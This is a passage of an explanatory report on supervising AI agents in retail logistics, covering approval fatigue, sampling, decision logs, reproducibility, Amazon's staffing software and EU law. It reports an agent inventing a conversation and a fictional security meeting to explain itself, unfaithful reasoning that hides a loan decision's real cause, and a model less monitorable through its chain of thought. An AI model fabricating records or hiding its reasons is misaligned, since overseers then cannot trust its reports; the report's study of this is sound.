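Fatigue probably explains some of the shift. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make its effect clear.

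Clearer displays may not be enough for supervisors to catch an AI's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that searches the web. People working with the agent on one task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

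Like a programmer, a buyer sees a long series of plausible proposals, most of them correct, while she has other work to do, so the habit of clicking "approve" probably carries over from coding to logistics. The exact rates are probably different, because an order for 300 kettles is easier to understand than a computer command, and software can compare it with last month's order. On the other hand, a programmer can test code within minutes and often restore the old version, while a buyer may need someone to check the shelf and won't see the result of an order for weeks. Anthropic warns that many of its findings may not apply outside coding.

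### Approval, monitoring and sampling

Each way of supervising the 10,000 daily decisions catches different mistakes:

| Arrangement | What it can catch | When | Labour per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | Mistakes visible in the proposal | Before any damage | 83 hours at 30 seconds each |
| Approve the 1% that software refers | Visible mistakes among those cases | Before any damage | 8 hours at 5 minutes each |
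| Monitor with a stop button | Faults that affect many decisions | After some have taken effect | 8 hours per shift |
| Review 100 random decisions the next day | Mistakes that keep recurring | After a day or more | 8 hours at 5 minutes each |

Approval is the only one of these checks that can prevent a single bad order, so it is worth the effort for the largest and least reversible decisions. People also seem to take bigger questions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections may be a matter of taste, but a buyer who reviews next month's ordering rule for kettles will probably do more good than one who approves each day's order.

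A stop button can limit a fault that repeats, but the supervisor needs time to notice the fault. If she takes five minutes to react, software that makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day will make about 100 more. Bainbridge notes that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who needs that long before pressing the button will let another 300 to 600 decisions through. If she has to watch for rare faults all day, she probably won't notice them, so an alarm has to alert her.

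Sampling suits frequent mistakes. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one mistake is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of orders are wrong, a daily sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a mistake, and a week of daily samples almost certainly includes several. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is under 10% on any one day, and it takes about a month of sampling to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A single disastrous order among the day's 10,000 has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the supplier may already have shipped it by the time the supervisor checks it.

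Reviewers also have to recognise the mistakes they see, and reviewing only a sample gives them time to look carefully. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that more time alone would have helped.

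*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must supervise agents while they work. That makes sense for a negotiation with a supplier, but supervising thousands of routine orders this way would bring back the workload that sampling is meant to avoid.

### Supervision that a company designs

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of these failures come from asking people to approve too many requests and giving them no feedback. A company can send them fewer requests and tell them how their decisions turned out.

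A company can measure how many mistakes a buyer catches by planting test cases in her queue, such as a false order for 400 kettles that the system will never send. Her catch rate is otherwise very hard to know. A precise estimate takes many cases, however. If she catches 5 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If she catches 25 out of 50, the range narrows to about 36% to 64%.

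Some evidence suggests that the feedback helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. However, every participant got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators will stop trusting the system. She cites a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work. The company should therefore tell the buyer that some cases are tests, and identify each test immediately afterward.

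Alerts on totals can reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single decision. Suppose an agent normally reroutes about 100 parcels a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault adds 20 needless reroutes a day. An alert set at 130 a day won't go off on most days. Over a week, the normal total is about 700 with a standard deviation of about 26, so the faulty total of 840 clearly stands out. The company would need a daily alert for sudden failures and a weekly one for smaller faults.

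Automation can also hide its own failures by compensating for them. In the plants Bainbridge described, automatic controls kept correcting for a developing fault until it was too large to control. An agent that kept covering a wrong stock record with rush transfers from other warehouses would hide the error in the same way. Because the shelves would stay full, an alert for empty shelves would not go off, but an alert on the number of rush transfers would. None of the experiments described here tested alerts on totals, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on failures such as Knight Capital's, where nobody had designed the warning emails as alerts.

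Regularly doing the work by hand can help staff keep their skills. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process themselves for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. A retailer could have each buyer order one group of products without the agent every week, choosing products where a mistake costs little. The hidden-defect study suggests that skill in the underlying job matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it didn't test whether regular practice preserves skill.

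Staff must also be able to run the site when the agent is off. Four planners who need two minutes per decision can make 960 in a day, less than a tenth of the 10,000. They therefore need simpler software to fall back on, such as the old ordering formula, along with last week's delivery routes and a list of what to handle first. Chilled food on the dock, for example, should come before new purchase orders, which can often wait a day. The fallback plan should also cover the loss of the usual screens, since Bainbridge warns that operators who depend on computer displays may struggle without them in an emergency.

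The company could practise by switching the agent off on a quiet morning every few months and counting how many parcels leave on time. Such drills can't cover every fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also says that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. A company that planned to save money by employing fewer planners may therefore have to spend more on training them. If it keeps too few to run the site without the agent, a manager who suspects a fault will hesitate to press the stop button, because stopping the agent would also stop the warehouse.

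## Whether a decision can be reconstructed and explained afterwards

A manager who has stopped an AI agent needs to know what went wrong before she switches it back on. An auditor would ask her what happened, whether the system would do it again, and why. She may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others. For example, a log can show where a truck went without showing why, and a system can repeat a decision that nobody can explain.

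| Question | Ordering formula | Trained control model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A few numbers are enough | The inputs, the model version and the output | Every message it read, every call to other software, and every reply |
| Would it do it again? | Yes, with the same inputs | Normally yes, if the company kept that version | Often, but not reliably |
| Why did it do it? | The calculation is the reason | Partly, by changing one input and rerunning the model | It can give a reason, which may not be the real one |

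With the kettle formula, an auditor needs only the target and the recorded stock to see why the software ordered 11. If the stock record is wrong, the formula will repeat the mistake every day, which makes the mistake easier to trace. Alibaba's trained ordering system is harder to explain. An auditor can read the five weights behind a target but can't tell why the neural network produced them.

### A pallet in the wrong place

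Suppose a retailer's AI agent has to send a pallet of 120 kettles to one of two distribution centres on a Tuesday. Bristol has 40 kettles and sells 20 a day, so its stock will last two days. Northampton has 300 and sells 30 a day, enough for ten days. The agent picks Northampton, and on Thursday Bristol runs out.

The cause was a stock count. Northampton was uploading new figures at the time, and for a quarter of an hour the system showed no kettles there at all. To find this out, the retailer needs the following record:

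| Item | In this case | What the retailer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data as they stood | At 14:10, Northampton 0 kettles, Bristol 40 | Whether the agent ignored a full warehouse or never saw one |
| Software and model version | The version installed on Monday | Whether Monday's update changed the agent's behaviour, and which other decisions to check |
| Instructions | Send stock to the centre that will run out first | Whether the agent broke a good rule or followed a bad one |
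| Options considered | Northampton, Bristol, or wait a day | Whether the agent rejected Bristol or never considered it |
| Limits in force | Up to 150 units without approval | Whether a planner should have seen the booking |
| Human changes | At 14:15 a planner moved the pickup to 16:00 | Whether the planner also changed the destination |
| Result | Delivered to Northampton on Wednesday | Whether the agent chose the wrong centre or the driver went to the wrong one |

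The data are probably the easiest item to lose, because many stock systems overwrite old figures. By Friday, the database shows 300 kettles at Northampton, so the agent's choice looks absurd. The manager might then rewrite instructions that were fine, and the next half-finished upload would mislead the agent again.

The retailer also needs a record of the steps in between. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend logging the full text the model received, its output, the action the software took based on that output, each reply from other software, and any retries or guardrail decisions. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends linking each action to the event before it. In this case, the booking would link back to the stock query at 14:10, and the query to the unfinished upload.

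The agent shouldn't write the record of its own decisions. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist. Its notes later described a meeting with the company's security team that never took place, which it used to explain its strange behaviour to staff. Separate software can record what passes between the agent and other systems. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, AgentTrace, which wraps the agent's functions and logs them as they run.

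People can alter records too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls for a chronological, tamper-evident record that also covers approvals and exceptions. A common method is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes the 0 to 300, the codes no longer match.

Storing decision records is cheap, since 10,000 decisions a day at 50 kilobytes each fill about 180 gigabytes a year. Finding the fault in a long record is harder, and AI cannot yet do it reliably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models given complete transcripts of failed runs could identify the earliest step that caused the failure. The best score was 52% on short runs, which averaged nine steps, and 39% on long runs, which averaged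 29. The models were better at naming the responsible agent, with top scores of 67% on short runs and 82% on long ones. A manager relying on them would therefore often know which agent to stop but not what to fix.

### Running the agent again

If the manager gives the agent the same task on Friday and it picks Bristol, she learns little, because the stock figure is now correct. For a fair test, she has to rerun the task with the same instructions and model version, using the recorded data and replies from other software.

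Even then, the answer can differ, as the agents' orders did in repeated runs of the Beer Game. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "Northampton" has a probability of 60% and "Bristol" 35%, two runs can book different trucks. The agent's later steps build on that booking, so one different token can change them too.

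A company can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. It can also keep the random draws but fix the seed, the number from which the software generates them. In a short program by Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, draw tokens at random but produce identical text because they use the same seed and run under the same conditions.

Commercial services rarely offer such controlled conditions. They process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which matters because computers round. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 100 quintillion and then subtracting 100 quintillion gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab,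 which identified varying server load as the main reason answers differ. According to msuiche, in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests in the lab's test produced 80 different answers. All 80 were the same for the first 102 tokens.

The lab also showed that engineers can fix this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports identical answers in 1,000 runs of a smaller model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. At that rate, work that needs ten servers would need 26. The paper also describes a method that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so a company could reserve it for large purchases.

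A company that rents its model has less control over whether a decision can be reproduced. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and offers a seed setting and a code that helps customers track changes to its system. If a provider withdraws the old version of a model, nobody outside the provider can rerun the decision.

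A manager can learn more from many replays of a decision than from one. Suppose the agent picks Northampton in 98 of 100 replays with the recorded stock of 0, but picks Bristol in 99 of 100 after she enters the correct figure of 300. The wrong stock figure almost certainly caused the original decision. If the agent still picked Northampton in 40 of 100 replays after the correction, she would have to look for another cause. Replays can miss a rare mistake, so the original log may be the only evidence that it happened.

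### The reasons an agent gives

Language-model agents can explain their decisions in plain sentences, and many write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. In the pallet example, the agent wrote that Northampton had no stock. The manager can check this against the recorded data, and in this case the lack of stock was also the real reason for the decision. But the agent could have written the same sentence if the real reason had been a carrier's email calling Northampton "the usual destination".

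According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for a model's written reasoning to be trustworthy, the facts the model receives have to affect its answer through that reasoning. In the paper's example of a failure, a question includes a misleading hint. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in decisions closer to business. The study tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail of an application at a time. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model never gave religion as a reason, but treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in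 one answer and decided in the other that good credit outweighed them.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Nobody could detect such an effect by reading one explanation. A retailer could test a purchasing agent the same way, for example by changing only a supplier's country and checking whether the agent changes its choice and mentions the country.

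An explanation can also be too vague to show why a model made a decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed with its answer. If an agent's explanation would justify sending a pallet to Bristol as well as to Northampton, the manager can't learn from it why the agent chose one over the other.

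The models in these tests are mostly older, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The company's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company also found Astra less likely to break safety and security restrictions overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Some outside experts are more worried that other companies will extend Astra's design until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient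 AI architecture* (2026).

One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal signals of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, whereas the model itself identified it at most 14% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had learned from labelled failures. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

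For now, a company should treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check against the data and replays. If the company must be able to justify each decision, it can let the agent read the messages and leave the final calculation to a formula. The auditor then has to check only the inputs the agent supplied.

### Three companies, three records

Suppose the agent noticed the corrected stock count at 14:25 and changed the destination to Bristol, but the pallet still went to Northampton. The retailer's log shows the change. The supplier's log shows that the supplier printed a Northampton label at 14:20, and the carrier's log shows that the driver delivered the pallet to the address on the label.

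With only its own log, the retailer would suspect that the supplier or the carrier had ignored the change. The three logs together suggest that the supplier printed the label five minutes too early and never replaced it. But if the supplier's clock was ten minutes slow, the supplier printed the wrong label after the retailer had sent the change. A receipt showing when the supplier's system got the message would help establish which happened.

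*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records consistent. That works if the retailer runs a shared platform. Three independent companies that exchange messages may have no such coordinator, so their contracts need to assign this responsibility. The contracts could require one shipment number in all three systems, synchronised clocks, a receipt for each message, and a minimum time for keeping records. The companies wouldn't have to show each other their prices or internal instructions unless a dispute arose.

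Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee compensation. Moving the pallet to Bristol costs $180, and 40 missed sales there lose the retailer $160 in profit, a total of $340. If the carrier caused the delay, a contract that caps compensation at its $120 freight charge would leave the retailer with at least $220 of the loss. The CMR convention, which governs most international road freight in Europe, generally sets such a cap for delays. If the supplier's contract puts all changes after 14:00 at the retailer's risk, the retailer bears the whole $340, even though the supplier could have replaced the label.

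A retailer may not recover much from its software vendor when an AI agent orders the wrong goods, since software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability and exclude lost profits. A supplier that ships those goods will expect payment just as if a human buyer had placed the order. A company should therefore read the liability clauses in its software contract before it sets an agent's spending limits, because it may have to bear most of the cost of the agent's mistakes.

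Few companies would argue over a single $340 loss, but with shared records they could settle a few hundred such cases once a quarter. A contract could also require any company that can't produce its part of the record to pay for the loss. Otherwise, a company with poor records may benefit from having lost the evidence against it.

### Whether people leave a better record

Supporters of human decision-making argue that a company can ask a planner why she made a decision. This is an advantage when she knew something that was missing from the data. For example, she might remember that a site manager had phoned to say the loading dock was closed, and an auditor could call him to check.

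But planners often keep little record of their decisions. A changed spreadsheet cell may show only the new destination, not the old one or the reason for the change. If the planner has to explain the change three weeks later, she must recall one decision among hundreds, and knowing how it turned out may bias her account.

People's explanations of their decisions can also miss the real cause. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody volunteered its position as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its loan decisions missed the real cause in much the same way.

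An auditor can also rerun the agent on the pallet problem 100 times without it knowing the outcome, whereas a planner who sees the problem again will remember it. Software can therefore leave better evidence than a planner of what happened and whether it would happen again, provided the company has kept the data and the model version. A company that installs an agent without logging has no record of the decision and nobody who remembers it.

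If a planner approves the agent's booking, the log will usually show her name and the time, but it should also show what was on her screen. If the screen gave Northampton's stock as 0, she approved a sensible choice based on wrong data. If it showed only the destination and an "approve" button, she had no chance to notice the mistake.

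## Software that directs warehouse workers: Amazon's staffing tools and the law

When staffing software makes a bad choice, workers can get hurt or lose pay, whereas sending a pallet to the wrong city costs a retailer a few hundred dollars. Workers also have legal rights against their employer. Amazon is the best-documented case. In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports, based on internal documents and Slack messages, about software that recommends where Amazon's warehouse managers should assign workers. Some managers were refusing to follow its recommendations.

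### What the tools do

The dispute involves three programs, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report. DOPLERS produces a staffing plan. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas during the shift. Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in.

According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, Full Facility Load Balancing combines parcel volumes, forecasts and other operating data, and recalculates about every three minutes. Suppose 12 people are loading parcels into outbound carts when fewer parcels start reaching them and the packing stations fall behind. The software flags two loaders, and a manager sends them to packing. Twenty minutes later, the packed parcels reach the loading area, and the software may flag both workers to return to loading.

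The pilot mainly targets cart loading. Amazon's analysts found that this job takes up a large share of the working time in robotic warehouses, and that workers spend much of that time idle at their stations. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (Drecksler, 2026) reports a projected saving of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the money would presumably come from paying for fewer hours, equivalent to roughly 3,500 full-time jobs. Amazon calls the figures inaccurate and says they come from hypothetical models, not real productivity.

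There is another reason to doubt a saving of this kind. In the simplest model of a queue, with one station and parcels that arrive at random, the average wait depends on u, the share of time the station is busy:

average wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u)

If a parcel takes one minute to handle, it waits four minutes on average when the station is busy 80% of the time, and 19 minutes when it is busy 95% of the time. Some idle time is therefore needed to keep waits short, and counting all of it as waste would overstate the waste.

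### Why managers override them

Managers complained that the software moved workers away after a brief dip in volume, which could recover within minutes. This is plausible because the software recalculates every three minutes. Suppose an area receives an average of 30 parcels every three minutes, arriving at random. The count will fall to 24 or fewer about three times an hour by chance. Over 15 minutes the average is 150, and a 20% drop, to 120 or fewer, has less than a 1% chance. Software that used the 15-minute count would rarely move anyone unnecessarily, but it would detect a real slowdown later. JD.com accepted the same trade-off with its delivery alerts.

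Other complaints were that the software stopped managers from reassigning idle workers, and stopped workers from accepting new tasks while the different systems synchronised. One manager reported that parcels kept circulating through the building because automatic reassignments had left too few people to handle them the first time, and wanted the system turned off until somebody fixed it.

Managers also had information about their workers that the software lacked. One asked whether it recognized that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, is far better at chasing parcels than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds.

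But some overrides served the manager more than the warehouse. Amazon's documents describe sites that kept too many people on a task, hid hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes in the rules. A manager who is responsible for the output of her area benefits from a spare loader even when he is needed more in packing. Similarly, the managers of the stocking model described earlier favoured the independent store owners they wanted to please. The Slack messages can't show how many overrides were of each kind. They come from a channel meant for reporting problems, so they probably overstate how often the software failed.

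### From advice to enforcement

Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations would not be enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. Their roadmap made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026, according to Drecksler's *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). The company would track each deviation, limit how far a manager could depart from the recommendation, and count a fall in manual interventions as a success. In an early test, a warehouse manager asked the engineers to switch enforcement off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager switched it off within minutes.

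Amazon rejects the premise of this account. A spokesperson said the company is testing the tools in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gives them better information. Amazon says that the quotations come from an early planning document and a Slack channel with a handful of managers, that the problems were neither widespread nor lasting, and that it is too soon to draw broad conclusions from a pilot.

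Both accounts can be true, since one describes plans and the other describes the present. The June documents set a target of reaching every robotics-enabled fulfilment centre in North America within the year, though Amazon says even that plan may change. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, from August, describes the stricter controls as still to come. However, the two accounts can't both describe the finished system, because if the software limits how far a manager may deviate, she no longer makes the final decision outside that limit. In public, Amazon has presented its newer tools as advice. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Eluna, an AI agent, as help for operators who make the decisions themselves.

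In spring 2019, Amazon executives told managers at the company's BFI4 warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended where to put workers and updated its advice every 15 minutes. According to BloombergQuint, managers could override it if they saw something go wrong but were mostly told to hold back. Shobe, who headed the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would have done better than the software.

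AutoFlow also responded too strongly at first to modest shifts in demand. Even earlier, it had recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, until its developers made it assign employees in whole numbers. Letting the software fail gave the developers something to learn from, but in the meantime Shobe's team had to carry out decisions the team thought were wrong. Seven years later, Amazon's managers were making the same complaint about a different program.

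### The missing comparison

Amazon's planners also defended enforcement on scientific grounds, arguing in one document that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it.

If the software predicts 5,000 parcels between two and three o'clock, anyone can check the prediction by counting the parcels afterwards, no matter who assigned the staff. It is harder to check whether Amazon should have moved two loaders to packing, because that depends on what would have happened with and without the move, and each shift shows only one of the two outcomes. If a manager rejects the move, Amazon never sees how it would have turned out.

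Comparing the shifts in which managers followed the software with those in which they didn't is no fairer than comparing the orders that buyers changed with those they left alone. Here are invented averages for late parcels per shift:

| Kind of shift | Software's staffing | Manager's staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (60 shifts) | 4 | 6 |
| Rushed (40 shifts) | 30 | 20 |

Suppose managers accept the software's staffing in 60 quiet shifts, with 4 late parcels each, and overrule it in 40 rushed shifts, with 20 each. Without the override, each rushed shift would have had 30 late parcels, so overruling the software prevented 10. If Amazon only compared the two groups, each override would appear to cause 16 late parcels. Enforcing the software's staffing in all 100 shifts would raise the average from 10.4 late parcels per shift to 14.4.

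Under permanent enforcement, Amazon would see the 14.4 but not the 10.4, and could compare the result only with earlier months, when volumes and staff were different. The planners are therefore right that measurement requires some enforcement, but wrong if they think it has to be general or permanent.

Amazon can make the comparison by randomising, as the car-parts trial did, but it should randomise whole shifts rather than single recommendations. Moving a worker at ten o'clock changes the backlog at half past ten, and a loader who helps with packing is no longer loading. Before each shift, a computer would decide at random whether the building enforces the software's staffing or lets managers decide. The company would then compare totals for the whole building, including late parcels, paid hours and parcels that went round twice.

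Managers would keep the right to stop any move that looked unsafe. Amazon should still count a shift with such a stop as enforced, because otherwise the software's record would omit the worst shifts.

A rule of thumb gives the number of shifts needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 · (s / d)²

Here s is the normal variation between shifts and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If labour hours per parcel typically vary by 5% between shifts and Amazon wants to detect a saving of 1%, it needs about 400 shifts of each kind. Ten warehouses with two shifts a day would produce those 800 shifts in 40 days. A careful trial would run somewhat longer, because results from the same building tend to be similar, but a few months is enough.

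The trial would also need accurate time records. If managers hide hours whenever they are free to decide, their shifts will look cheaper than they were. Tighter enforcement could make this worse, because a manager who can't openly refuse a move has more reason to avoid it by misreporting hours.

### Pace and injuries

A trial that measured only parcels and paid hours could favour a system that wears workers out. The US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, investigated Amazon's warehouses and published a staff report in December 2024. According to the report, Amazon requires workers to finish each task within a set time and limit the minutes they are not actively working. The company tracks both daily and disciplines workers who are too slow. The report also found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average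 in 2023.

The most damaging evidence came from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. Employees found a link between pace and injuries and recommended easing the discipline for slow work, but Amazon didn't adopt the recommendation. The company responded that the committee had relied on selective and outdated information, that a second internal team had reviewed Soteria and found its conclusions invalid, and that Amazon's injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019. Sanders is a longstanding critic of Amazon, and the company has an interest in defending itself. Its injury rate could also have fallen and still be above the industry's.

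Amazon's warehouse robots provide partial evidence of what happens when machines influence the pace of work. A 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots between 2016 and 2019. Those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. Brian Greenwood, one of the researchers, says in JawaPos's *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) that robots can set the pace of work and that the pressure to keep up can cause strains and sprains.

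Robots that fetch shelves spare workers some of the physical load. Staffing software could bring the same faster pace without that relief, because load balancing removes pauses but doesn't make the boxes lighter. The software could also help workers by moving them between tasks, but only if Amazon designs the moves so that workers use different muscles. None of these studies tested staffing software, so its effect on injuries is unknown.

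The 40-day trial wouldn't settle whether enforcement causes more injuries. At 6 injuries per 200,000 working hours and 5,000 hours per shift, a warehouse would have about 60 injuries in 400 shifts. If enforcement raised that to 80, the trial would miss the difference more often than not, because injury counts vary so much by chance. Strains can also build up over weeks, so enforced shifts one week may cause an injury in a shift run by managers the next. To measure the effect on injuries, Amazon would have to assign each building to one arrangement or the other for many months.

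### Pay and dismissal

Moving workers can also affect how the company judges them. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes how warehouse workers in Britain must meet a pace that an algorithm sets, known as the "rate". Suppose the software moves a packer three times in a ten-hour shift, and each move takes five minutes of walking and logging in. She loses 15 minutes, or 2.5% of the shift. If the performance system counts those minutes as idle, her record gets worse because she followed the staffing system's instructions. Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher, told Knowledge at Wharton about a similar problem, in which workers lose pay while they wait for a boss's approval. An employer that uses both kinds of software should make sure that the performance system has a record of the moves.

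Workers may also lose pay if the system succeeds. If Amazon uses the 7 million saved hours to cut or shorten shifts, rather than to slow hiring or reduce overtime, some of the $193 million comes out of their wages.

Dismissal is the hardest of these decisions to undo. Digital Trends covered documents about warnings and terminations that Amazon's tracking system generated automatically. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fires employees, and that workers first receive coaching and training. Even a system not intended for firing can do it by accident. During the pandemic, Amazon's software for personal leave jammed and sent out a wave of job-abandonment notices, and staff had to scramble to save the workers' jobs, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation relayed by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Like the repricing fault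 on Amazon's UK site, this one error affected many people at once, but it threatened their jobs rather than their stock.

A right of appeal helps only if somebody considers the appeal. Drivers in Amazon Flex, who deliver parcels in their own cars, had ten days to contest a termination. According to The Batch, drivers told Bloomberg that the replies seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded. A driver who lost could pay $200 for arbitration. Amazon said that human managers review drivers with poor scores and that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision.

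The scores may be unreliable too. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of how Amazon warehouse workers respond to algorithmic management, takes its title from the games people play with a system that measures them. If workers adapt to the measurements and managers edit the time sheets, the data may still be good enough for planning the next day's shift, but they are a much weaker basis for firing someone.

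### The rules in Europe

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that makes decisions about terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The list covers a tool that picks one worker over another because he is faster, but probably not one that only calculates that packing needs two more people.

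If Amazon addressed the managers' complaint by teaching the software to tell individual workers apart, and used it in Europe, the tool would probably become high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts some listed software that does only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never software that profiles individuals. The change could also lead to discrimination, since a model that learns which workers are fast may give older workers the worst hours. A manager can discriminate in the same way, but her decisions affect one team at a time.

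For high-risk systems, the Act's main duties on oversight and records are these:

- The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- The employer must give the oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.
- The system must log events automatically, and the employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
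- The employer must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

Hard enforcement would be difficult to reconcile with the first of these if nobody on site could overrule the software. But the Act doesn't require every shift manager to have this power, so a company could reserve it for the head of the warehouse. Six months of logs may also be too little for a dispute about a dismissal, and a log of events may not contain everything in the decision record described earlier.

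These duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives European workers some protection. Under it, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Dismissing a packer is significant enough to qualify, and cancelling her shifts week after week may be, but moving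 her to another table for an hour hardly is.

An employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. That year, the EU's Court of Justice also held that an automatically calculated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having a manager confirm each dismissal within seconds would therefore probably give an employer little legal protection. The low catch rates in the approval experiments suggest that it would also do little to protect workers.

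The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about dismissal but covers fewer people. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive applies to platforms that organise paid work through an app or website, such as many courier services, so it will not normally protect warehouse employees.

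### The rules in the United States

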